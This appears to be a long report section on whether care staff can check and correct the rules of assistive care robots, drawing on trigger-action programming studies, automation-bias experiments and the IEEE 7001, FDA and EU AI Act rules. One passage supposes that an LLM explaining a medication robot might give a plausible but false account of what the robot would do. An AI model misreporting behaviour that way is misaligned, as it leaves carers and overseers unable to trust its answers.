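Reviewing a robot's log takes time even when its rules are simple. If 20 residents each get ten prompts a day, the log has 200 new entries daily. At five seconds each, they take about 17 minutes to read, and nearly all record a prompt that went out on time. Care homes are unlikely to keep this up. Conversations take longer to review, since a Speaking Memories transcript has about 16 exchanges per session. The statistics on its website are quicker to read, but a carer can't use an average engagement score to find the question that upset someone.

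Software could pick out the entries most worth reading, such as refusals, alerts, unanswered prompts and changes to the settings. It should add a few others at random to catch confident errors like those of Tyshka and Louie's robot. Reading fifteen entries a day would take little more than a minute, although following up even one could take much longer.

Staff also need a set occasion for updating the robot's prompts, because a prompt can go out of date without anyone noticing. Care teams already review a resident's care plan when the resident's medicines or abilities change. If the plan lists each prompt and the reason for it, whoever stops an evening tablet will see that the robot still gives the reminder for it.

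## Can people without programming training check a robot's rules?

A care team can keep a robot's prompts up to date only if it understands what the prompts will do. Most experiments on this kind of understanding involve lamps and thermostats. Millions of people use services like IFTTT ("if this, then that") to write rules for their homes, such as *if it starts raining, turn the lights on*. Researchers call this trigger-action programming. The rules resemble those of a simple assistance policy, and many people who write them have never programmed, so their mistakes give some idea of the mistakes carers might make.

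### Events, states and endings

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, distinguish between triggers that are events, which happen at one moment, such as the doorbell ringing, and triggers that are states, which last for a while, such as rain. Some actions also finish as soon as the system does them, such as sending an email, while others have a lasting effect, such as turning on a lamp, which stays on until something turns it off.

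In an online study, 60 people, just over half of whom had never programmed, read a set of simple rules for a house and predicted what it would do. When an event triggered the rule, 76 per cent of answers said that the action would start at once. When a state triggered it, only 37 per cent said so, and many people thought the action could start at any time while the state lasted.

People also disagreed about when actions end. The lights in these rules stay on unless another rule turns them off. On this point, 56 per cent of answers were correct when the trigger was an event, but only 33 per cent were when it was a state. (One sentence in the paper reverses the second figure, but the chart makes it clear.) Many people evidently assumed that lights turned on because of rain would go off when the rain stopped.

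In a second study, 42 people wrote rules themselves. One task was to keep the heating off except when it was below 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside. Thirty-three people wrote a rule to turn the heating on, but only six also wrote one to turn it off. Another task was to send yourself an email on days when you get to work by nine. Half the participants combined two events, *I arrive at work* and *it turns 9:00 am*. This rule sends the email only if you arrive at exactly nine.

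In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), Brackenbury and colleagues showed 153 people a series of ready-made rules without telling them that anything was wrong. Half of the rules contained one of ten kinds of fault. For most kinds, people predicted a rule's behaviour less accurately when it had a fault. This is a problem for reviewers, who most need to predict the behaviour of faulty rules.

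### When is a dose due?

The invented medication robot has the same ambiguity in its first fact, whether a dose is due. Suppose the woman goes out before eight, leaves the bottle closed, and comes home at two in the afternoon. What the robot does depends on what "due" means:

| "A dose is due" means | At 8:05 | At 2 pm |
|---|---|---|
| the moment the clock reaches eight | does nothing | does nothing |
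| from eight until ten | points to the bottle | does nothing |
| from eight until the next dose | points to the bottle | guides her towards the tablet |

A nurse could agree with every rule and still expect the wrong row of this table to apply. She can't tell from the rules which row is right, and she needs to know because whether a tablet at two o'clock is harmless depends on the medicine.

The rule about refusal has a similar fault. Refusing is an event, but the robot stores it as a lasting state, and under the rule it alerts the carer whenever that state holds. If the robot checks its rules once a minute, the daughter will get more than a thousand messages before the next morning. An engineer would normally prevent this, but the nurse can't tell from the rule whether the engineer did.

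Clearer wording helps people check rules. Zancanaro (2022) found that people distinguished event triggers from state triggers more easily when rules used WHEN for events and WHILE for states, as in *when the clock reaches eight, while the bottle is closed, remind her*. A description of how the system evaluates its rules also seemed to help people spot rules that didn't work as intended. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, report that the word "if" does little to help people separate events from states.

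### Thirty people look for faults

Finding and repairing a fault is harder than reading a rule. *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 people in a simulated house with 162 devices. Each person got five sets of nearly correct rules, watched something go wrong, such as a blind opening while people slept, and tried to find and fix the fault.

Ten people worked with only the rules and an editor. On four of the five tasks, at most two of them found a complete solution. Five completely solved the easiest task, which only required changing the time in one rule. In 21 of their 50 attempts, they misunderstood how the parts of a rule fit together, and all 21 attempts failed. Many treated an event as a state, although the tutorial they had all received covered the difference, so good wording and a short lesson may not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

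Another common mistake was to add a rule instead of correcting one. Some people who wanted to keep the blind shut at night wrote a rule to close it at ten, believing this would cancel the older rule that opened it when the room got dim. It didn't, because each rule works independently. A carer could easily make the same mistake with a robot. If she adds *at noon, stop prompting* so that a resident can eat in peace, and the rule about five minutes still applies, the robot may start again at 12:05.

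The other 20 people had help from software that suggested repairs. Ten of them marked on a timeline what should or shouldn't have happened. For the other ten, the software worked this out from what they had corrected by hand, such as closing a blind that had just opened. Both groups solved more tasks overall, but they were just as confused about the rules:

| | Rules and editor only | Marked the faults | Faults inferred |
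|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with confusion about a rule's parts | 21 | 23 | 20 |
| … of which successful | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| Average time per task | 4 min 54 s | 10 min 57 s | 5 min 57 s |
| Average usability score (SUS) | 71.7 | 74.9 | 72.6 |

The software therefore let people choose a correct repair without understanding it. This helps when a window blind keeps opening, but a nurse who approves a change to a medication robot should know why the change is right. Misunderstandings also led people to reject good repairs. In ten of the 100 assisted attempts, participants turned down every correct suggestion. One woman rejected a repair because she thought an extra WHILE condition would make the blind open more often, but it would have made it open less often.

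Assisted participants also misread rules far more often, for example taking "outside" for "office" or "above" for "below". They did this in 28 and 18 attempts in the two assisted groups, compared with one in the unassisted group. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people misread rules more easily when they haven't written them. If so, reviewers are also prone to these mistakes, because they read rules that someone else wrote.

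The most worrying result for care is that participants rarely used the software to check for side effects. It could show what each repair would have changed in the house's past, and the researchers demonstrated this beforehand, but participants looked at it in only nine of 100 attempts.

The usability scores in the table barely differ, although one group failed nearly everything and the others did much better. This experiment suggests that usability scores, including those for the medication robot, JESSIE and CARMEN, are a poor measure of whether people can get the rules right.

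Programming experience helped slightly, but not always. In a garage door task, seven unassisted people gave up because they wanted to use a loop, which the system doesn't have. Six of the seven had programmed before. They needed only one rule, to close the door when a sensor stopped detecting something.

Success also depends heavily on the task. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, McCall, Zeng and colleagues surveyed 447 people about tools that check home rules for dangerous patterns. In some scenarios, over 90 per cent wrote a suitable safety requirement, and in others nobody did. Participants didn't always object to the patterns the tools flagged. A test for carers should therefore use several kinds of fault, and people who know the resident should agree beforehand that each one is a fault.

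Missing conditions are a particularly common fault. Nandi and Ernst (2016) used software to check 96 rules that users had written for their homes, and found that 80 per cent had too few triggers. The robot that guides a woman towards a second tablet has the same kind of fault, because its rules don't mention the pill box. Letting people step through the rules may help. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) describes an exploratory study with 15 people, in which highlighting possible problems and simulating the rules one step at a time helped participants find and understand problems. But a simulation can only include facts that somebody has thought of.

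### Sixteen cases or four thousand

Each yes/no fact doubles the number of situations a policy has to cover, so *n* facts give 2ⁿ situations. The medication robot's four facts give 16, which a nurse could check in under three minutes at ten seconds each. Twelve facts give 4,096, which would take her more than 11 hours. The number of facts quickly reaches twelve once engineers add ones about the pill box, visitors, whether the woman is awake, whether she has eaten, and a few more.

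She doesn't have to read every case, because a short list of rules can cover thousands of them. But she has to work out which rule applies when several fit. Suppose she moves the refusal rule above the one about the open bottle. In the 16-case policy, this changes the two cases in which a dose is due, the bottle has been open and the woman has refused, one where five minutes have passed and one where they haven't. If the same rules use twelve facts and no other rule takes priority, the move changes 2⁹ = 512 cases. One sentence still describes them all: *a dose is due, the bottle has been open, and the woman has refused*.

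Software can compare the old and new policies in every case and write that sentence. She would still have to decide whether the change is right in all 512 cases. In some of them, for instance, a visiting nurse might already be dealing with the refusal, and the software has no information about the nurse's habits.

People can also state what must always or never happen and leave software to write the rules. AutoTap, a system for smart homes, translates such requirements into linear temporal logic, as JESSIE does with a clinician's cards. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes when they stated requirements than when they wrote the rules themselves. A carer might find *never prompt her after a refusal* easier to check than an ordered list of rules, though the carer would still have to think of every requirement that matters.

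### Tables, trees and sentences

The same policy can appear as a table, a tree, a list of rules or a paragraph. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, asked people to answer questions using several of these formats. Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and preferred them. However, these policies classified single cases, as a bank does with loan applications, rather than choosing actions over time.

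For policies that act over time, the format people like may not be the one they understand best. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Policy Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making Systems*, presented an agent's policy as a tree, a program or one of two kinds of text. Participants rated the text as easier to use, but they predicted the agent's behaviour better from the tree. A care home that asked staff which format they wanted might therefore choose one they understand less well.

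Gombolay's laboratory has also studied people who can see the decision tree of an agent they work with. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021), Paleja and colleagues found that seeing the tree helped novices but gave experts too much information. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), they had 50 people play a cooperative cooking game with an artificial teammate. Teams improved more when people could change the teammate's tree than when they could only see it. But teammates with unreadable policies performed better overall, and a simple hand-written strategy beat all the learned ones. For a task as small as a medication prompt, a hand-written policy may well be the easiest to read and also perform best.

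### Sixty people edit behaviour trees

Behaviour trees, the procedures FEAST uses to feed people, are harder to edit than a list of prompts. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2026) tested an editor called BETR-GUI, in which an AI assistant suggests and improves trees. The assistant combines a large language model with a planner and two methods that search for improvements by trial and error.

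The 60 participants were mainly engineering or computer science students and professional software developers. After a five-minute video and five minutes of practice, they programmed a simulated robot to stack cubes, set a table and sort rubbish, with 15 minutes for each task. Everyone worked once by hand, once with the full assistant and once with part of the assistant missing. A score of 0 means the tree fails immediately, and 100 is the best score any participant achieved.

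| Who built the tree | Average score |
|---|---|
| person alone | 30.2 |
| assistant alone, given the person's goal | 88.1 |
| person with assistant | 91.1 |

Even professional programmers found behaviour trees difficult with only 15 minutes, and those with more experience of such trees scored higher. Nurses would probably need much more practice. The study also left random events out of its tasks because early trials suggested that people couldn't handle them in the time, but such events are very common in a dining room.

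Styrud and colleagues conclude that the human still plays an important role, because people with the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone. But the difference was only three points, and some of it may come from people making the trees smaller and the movements shorter, which the score also rewards. The person's largest contribution may have been the goal, which the assistant also had when it worked alone.

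None of this shows whether anyone understood the finished tree. The researchers compared each participant's best score, and someone could have loaded the assistant's suggestion, run it and accepted the result without reading a node. Planting a mistake for participants to find would have tested their understanding. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robo-Blocks* that programs written by language models can hide important parts of a robot's behaviour and lead beginners to rely on the model too much. Their system gives beginners an editable story and a list of goals before they build the program from blocks.

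Some participants also trusted the assistants too little. Some refused to load a suggestion that already solved the task, said they could do better, and then found no solution. Others gave up on the weaker assistants after one bad suggestion. One wrote that the assistant "seemed like it was out to get me".

### When clinicians get wrong advice

A bad system can still mislead clinicians, even though they know far more about their patients than the participants in these studies knew about simulated cubes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Some then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model, and others from a model with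 a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in people aged 80 or over. The explanations were coloured maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| standard model | +2.9 |
| standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| biased model | −11.3 |
| biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

Clinicians could ignore the biased model's advice, but it still lowered their performance by 11 points. Explanations recovered only about two of those points, and even that could have been due to chance.

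Training people to use AI may not stop them from following its wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave two groups of AI-trained doctors advice from an LLM. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. Diagnostic scores averaged about 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second.

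In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that explanations like these can't justify an individual decision. A map that highlights part of a lung shows which area influenced the model's output, but not whether the influence came from an infection, a rib or a smudge. Doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend that hospitals rely on thorough testing instead.

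Jabbour and colleagues' result doesn't show that readable rules fail, because they didn't test any. The maps in their study are post-hoc explanations, which Rudin also rejects. If clinicians had seen the biased model's rule written as *if the patient is 80 or older, diagnose pneumonia*, many would presumably have noticed what was wrong with it.

But people who can follow a rule can still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

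How much of this applies to an assistive robot depends on when the person sees the robot's decision. The therapist who approves each response of Tyshka and Louie's robot is in much the same position as the clinicians. She has a few seconds to judge a proposal and may accept it because it looks plausible. A nurse who reads a medication policy in the staff room has more time and can try it on invented cases. She is also less likely to have an answer for a particular patient in front of her. But if an LLM drafted the policy, she is again judging a finished proposal and may check it less carefully than her own idea. The diagnostic studies therefore give good reason to worry about case-by-case approvals, but they don't show how well people review rules in advance.

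### A four-part test of reviewability

These experiments suggest how to find out whether a policy is reviewable by the people who will live with it. A carer or clinician gets the policy in the form in which the manufacturer supplies it, and has to do four things:

| Part | Example with the medication robot | A pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the action in a new case | She opened the bottle at 8:02 and closed it again. Nobody has refused. What happens at 8:06? | The robot stops prompting, because the bottle has been open since eight. |
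| Find a planted fault | The refusal rule now stands below the five-minute rule. | The carer finds that a refusal won't stop the next prompt. |
| Make a correct change | Leave ten minutes between prompts instead of five. | The new policy gives the right action in every test case. |
| Notice side effects | What else does the ten-minute change affect? | Full guidance starts at 8:20 instead of 8:10. |

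Each part needs its own score because success in one is weak evidence of success in the others. People in the apartment study got better at predicting and worse at catching mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants who had assistance often made the right repair while misunderstanding the rule, and they hardly ever checked what else the repair would change.

Some of the policies in the test should have no faults. If five of ten policies each contain a fault, a carer who calls all ten faulty will catch all five faults but also report five that don't exist. In a care home, those false reports would waste an engineer's time, and staff might then stop reporting anything.

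The standard for passing should also be high, because failures on separate parts add up. If four in five carers pass each part and the parts are independent, 41 per cent (0.8⁴) will pass all four. The same people would tend to do well on every part, so the true figure would probably be higher, but a home could still have shifts when nobody on duty can review the robot.

None of the assistive-robot projects described so far had carers or clinicians complete all four parts. The occupational therapist who adapted FEAST made correct changes, but judged the results alone and was given no planted faults. The Pittsburgh users and therapists rated decision trees but, as far as the researchers report, never had to predict the robot's next action. Zhang and colleagues came closest, but their study used lamps and blinds instead of a robot and included no carers.

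Most research on robot programming has not studied whether people without programming training can check a robot's rules. Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang (2021), in *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming*, reviewed 45 systems for people who aren't robotics experts, but only a few were for healthcare workers or caregivers. They excluded another 32 papers that reported no user evaluation. Stegner, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming*, used 26 minutes of tutorial videos to train 21 people to program a household robot by speaking and drawing. They studied the participants' experience of programming, and 12 of the 21 had programmed before.

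The four-part test would cost less because it needs no robot, only the rules, a simulator and perhaps two dozen carers for an hour each. The carers should include night staff and relatives as well as people who are comfortable with computers. Some should repeat the test after a month, since few people will read the rules every day.

The results would also show what to improve. If carers predict well but miss side effects, the software should automatically display every changed case before it accepts an edit. If they can't predict what the robot will do, better displays of changes won't help much, so the manufacturer should first try fewer rules, clearer words for events and states, or a table instead of a paragraph. If they find the planted faults but can't fix them, they can still report faults, as long as someone at the manufacturer will fix them.

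## What standards and laws require of a reviewable decision

The four-part test is only a proposal, but manufacturers already face standards and laws on whether people can follow a machine's decisions. These rules were written for different readers, and a robot can satisfy one without being any easier for a carer to check. The invented medication robot, which reminds, guides and alerts a carer, shows how much the rules differ.

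### IEEE 7001: separate scores for separate readers

IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body. It grades transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield and colleagues describe the 2021 draft, and the final standard may word some levels differently. For users of a robot, the draft has four defined levels above zero:

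- 1: a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances
- 2: an interactive visualisation or simulation of the same information
- 3: a function that answers "why did you just do that?"
- 4: a function that answers "what would you do if …?"

A higher level is not always more useful to a reviewer. The robot's five rules, printed in the manual, would count only as level 1, but a nurse could use them to check all 16 cases. A level 3 answer covers only one past action, such as pointing to the bottle. Because the draft requires honest information, a plausible but false answer shouldn't count, but assessors only have to establish that the function is present. To check whether its answers are true, they would have to compare many of them with the log.

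At level 4, the woman could ask what the robot would do if she forgot her medicine, an example from Winfield and colleagues. The robot can answer by running its own rules. Her daughter could ask a better question, which is what the robot would do if her mother had already taken the tablet from the pill box. The robot would guide her mother to a second tablet, but it can't work this out because its rules leave out the pill box. An LLM answering for the robot might well say that the robot would leave her mother alone, because a sensible helper would.

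For accident investigators, the levels describe what the robot must record, and each one includes those below it.

| Level | What it adds | Example from 8:10 on the pill-box morning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a recording of the robot's surroundings | the woman says, "I've had it" |
| 2 | time-stamped sensor readings, commands and movements | cap closed; robot turns towards her |
| 3 | high-level decisions, in a standard format | begin full guidance |
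| 4 | the reasons for those decisions | dose due, bottle closed, no refusal, five minutes passed |
| 5 | tools for viewing the log | a timeline of the morning |

A useful decision log needs level 4. At level 3, an investigator could see that the robot began to guide her but would have to work out why. Only the recording could show the pill box, and the recording would have to go back at least 20 minutes, to when she took the first tablet. The draft describes recorders only in general terms. A camera that runs all morning in someone's kitchen is a serious intrusion, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with privacy.

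In one worked example, an imaginary company makes a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. The company chooses level 3 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The medication robot also has few behaviours, but its mistakes are more dangerous, so there is a good case for logging the reasons for its decisions as well.

A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so a manufacturer could comply by supplying a manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a bare claim of compliance misleading, and a care home should ask for the robot's scores for all five groups. None of the levels they list for users or investigators requires that anyone be able to change the robot's rules.

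### The American exemption for advice that a professional can check

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
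2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

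The latest official interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 29 January, just over three weeks after the version it replaced. The guidance doesn't discuss care robots, but applying it to each function of the medication robot separately gives fairly clear results.

| Function | Who receives it | Probable result |
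|---|---|---|
| a reminder to take the tablet | the woman | not exempt |
| guidance to the bottle | the woman | not exempt |
| an alert that she has refused | her daughter | not exempt |
| an urgent alert that she has refused her heart medicine | a nurse | not exempt |
| a monthly summary that suggests a later prompt or a medication review | a nurse | exempt if it meets all four criteria |

The first three functions fail the third criterion because of who receives their advice. The FDA regards software that advises patients or caregivers as a device. Nurses and occupational therapists count as professionals if they have a licence, registration or certificate, but the daughter does not, however well she understands the five rules. When a robot turns and points by itself, it also isn't recommending anything to a professional, and it has already acted by the time a nurse could review its reasons.

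The urgent alert goes to a professional but leaves her too little time to consider its basis. According to a comment in the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance moved most of its discussion of urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, and what stayed under the third may have been an oversight. The 29 January version deletes references to urgency on two pages. These changes make little difference to the robot, because software for urgent decisions still does not meet all the criteria.

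A robot that is not exempt may still be legal. The FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some functions, based on its understanding of their risks, and a simple reminder might be one of them. Guiding someone towards a medicine is harder to defend as harmless. If the robot also used its camera to judge whether the woman was medically confused, it would be analysing images for a medical purpose and would fail the first criterion too.

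For a nurse to "independently review" the monthly summary, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer explain in plain language which information the software uses, how developers built and tested it, and how its logic applies to this patient. The output should point out missing or unexpected data. The inputs shouldn't omit anything material, which is a good reason to tell the nurse that the summary doesn't cover the pill box. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it isn't exempt, partly because the professional can't see which variables most influenced its suggestion.

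This is a substantial demand for explanation, but it doesn't require an interpretable policy. Software based on machine learning can qualify if the professional gets enough information about it, even if she can't change its rules or get a fault corrected.

The exemption also gives this robot's manufacturer little reason to write readable rules, because the functions that address the woman and her daughter count as devices whether they run on five sentences of rules or a neural network. Congress could reasonably treat professionals differently, since they know more medicine. But the FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and clinicians, too, have followed bad software advice in experiments.

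### Which European date applies to which robot

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. A care robot can become high-risk in two main ways. It can have a use listed in Annex III, such as recognising emotions or deciding who gets essential public services. Under Article 6(1), it can also be high-risk if its AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product.

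The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by a law firm, distinguishes stand-alone systems, whose duties begin on 2 December 2027, from AI inside regulated products, whose duties begin on 2 August 2028. For care robots sold in the EU, the dates would probably work out like this:

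| Robot | Why it would be high-risk | Date |
|---|---|---|
| one that infers emotion from faces, as Speaking Memories does | a use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| the medication robot, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Article 6(1) | 2 August 2028 |
| a robot arm, sold as machinery, with a learned safety system that needs outside assessment | Article 6(1), but through machinery law | new machinery rules by 2 August 2028 |
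| a reminder timetable with no listed use or safety component | it probably wouldn't be | none |

A medication robot could move between rows without any change to its rules, because medical device law depends on the purpose the manufacturer declares. The robot may well be a medical device if its packaging says it helps people with dementia follow their treatment, but may not be if the packaging describes friendly reminders for busy households. Its risk class matters too, because manufacturers can assess most devices in the lowest class themselves, and Article 6(1) then doesn't apply. A stress sensor like Maatje's could also move a timetable robot into the first row if the sensor infers emotions from the client's body.

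The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only user assistance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Choosing the next photograph is a convenience, but a manufacturer could hardly describe the medication policy as mere assistance, because a failure that guides someone to a second dose endangers her.

It is less clear whether the five rules count as AI. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, but the European Union's new list of AI technologies for assessment bodies includes expert and knowledge-based systems. The robot also depends on software that recognises a spoken refusal, which is almost certainly AI. The Act might therefore cover only this software, the least readable part of the robot, and leave out its readable rules.

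Many robots will remain exempt from the new duties after the relevant date. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling the model without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A home that buys a robot in 2029 should therefore ask when the first unit of that model was sold.

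### What staff would get from the European duties

The Omnibus did not amend the articles of the AI Act that matter most for reviewing a high-risk robot's decisions:

- Article 12: the robot must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 13: its instructions must explain its abilities and limits, how to interpret its output, and how to collect and read the logs.
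- Article 14: its design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice faults, override its decisions and stop it.
- Article 26: an organisation that uses it must give the oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

These requirements would help a care home. A nurse could find out that the robot treats a closed bottle as an untaken dose, and someone on each shift would have the authority to stop the robot. But Article 12 doesn't expressly require logs to record the reason for each ordinary decision, so a log at IEEE's level 2 or 3 might be enough to comply. Article 14 lets the nurse override the robot but gives her no right to change the rule that will keep causing the same mistake.

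The Act's duties for deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system, don't apply to the daughter because her use is private and non-professional. The manufacturer still has to supply a robot that a person can oversee, but the Act doesn't require her to appoint anyone to oversee it in her mother's kitchen.

Organisations also have a duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, even when a system isn't high-risk. The Omnibus weakened this duty, and the duty expressly doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding. A care home could offer a short course without checking whether anyone can predict what the robot will do.

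For robots that fall under machinery law, the Omnibus removes most of the AI Act's direct duties and requires the European Commission to write corresponding ones into the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. The new rules must reflect the Act's requirements on logging, instructions and oversight, but they don't have to reflect Article 26, which requires the care home to appoint a competent overseer. That duty could therefore disappear for a robot arm, though it would remain for a high-risk medical device. For medical devices, the Commission may also limit some of the manufacturer's AI duties where medical law already gives equal protection.

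The Machinery Regulation sets its own recording duty from January 2027. If a machine's behaviour can evolve and it works with some autonomy, its control system must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. Manufacturers must keep this data for a year after collection. The Regulation also requires a five-year log of interventions and of new versions of safety software. Both records are meant to prove to national authorities that the machine complies, so these provisions give a nurse no right to read them.

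The word "safety-related" also limits what the records contain. If a feeding arm slows down near someone's face, its safety system has made a decision that belongs in the record. When the medication robot decides to remind the woman again, it is probably not performing a safety function as the term is used for machinery, even though the reminder could lead to a second dose.

### Records and explanations without readable rules

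None of these rules requires a policy that a carer can follow from situation to action.

| Rule | Explanation | Record |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 (voluntary) | why the robot acted, from level 3 for users | reasons for decisions, from level 4 for investigators |
| US exemption | the basis of a recommendation, for a professional | not a condition |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | enough for an organisation to interpret the output | events relevant to risk and monitoring |
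| Machinery Regulation | none for each decision | safety-related decisions, for authorities |

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring correction. It requires that the same kind of machine can be corrected at all times so that it remains inherently safe, but it doesn't oblige the manufacturer to act when a carer reports a badly timed reminder.

Legislators had a reason not to require readable rules, since this could exclude a helpful conversational robot whose policy nobody can write as a short set of rules. But they could have required manufacturers to publish the rules that are readable, such as thresholds, alert conditions, and the list of facts the robot uses.

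### Who answers for a changed setting

If the nurse uses the robot's menu to change the wait between prompts from five minutes to ten, the manufacturer almost certainly remains responsible for the robot as a product. Under the AI Act, a user who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, but changes that the manufacturer planned for in its original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The manufacturer offered ten minutes as an option, so it should have checked that ten minutes was safe. Fixed limits on edits, like FEAST's, show which settings the manufacturer has accepted responsibility for, which is another reason to use them.

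Medical device law also protects the nurse. Under Article 16 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes a device's intended purpose, or modifies it so that it may no longer comply, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. But there is an exception for people who adapt a device for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose. Setting the robot to wait longer for one slow walker fits that exception well. A care home that rewrote the rules for all 20 residents would have a weaker claim to the exception.

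| Change | Who probably takes on the manufacturer's duties |
|---|---|
| the nurse selects ten minutes from the menu | the original manufacturer keeps them |
| an occupational therapist adapts the robot's wording for one patient | the original manufacturer keeps them |
| the home turns a companion robot into a high-risk medication robot | the home |
| a contractor disables a safety limit on a feeding arm | the contractor, or the home that ordered the work |

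Changes to an LLM's prompt are harder to classify than changes to menu settings, because a manufacturer can test every setting but can't foresee every sentence a carer might add. If a care home tells a conversational robot to advise residents about missed doses, it has probably changed the robot's purpose. If the home changes only the robot's style, and this causes the robot to drop a safety instruction, the purpose is the same but the robot may be less safe. The manufacturer could reduce the uncertainty by letting carers edit only marked parts of the prompt and testing those parts.

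When a home becomes the new provider under the AI Act, the Omnibus requires the original provider to hand over the necessary documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A home that overlooks this restriction could take on a provider's obligations without any help in meeting them.

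The daughter is less likely to become a manufacturer by accident. The Machinery Regulation exempts non-professionals who substantially modify their own machines for their own use, although it's unclear whether that covers a daughter who modifies her mother's robot. The Medical Device Regulation's exception for individual patients would also help her.

Keeping the manufacturer's duties with the manufacturer doesn't determine who pays if someone is hurt. A nurse who chose ten minutes without checking the prescription could still be negligent under national law, and her employer may be liable for her negligence. For products sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court can presume the product was defective.

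The robot's log could then be the deciding evidence, but only if it records changes to settings as well as prompts. An entry such as *wait changed from five to ten minutes by the day nurse, at the daughter's request, because her mother walks slowly* would show who made the change and why. The manufacturer's test records would be needed to show whether a ten-minute wait was ever safe.
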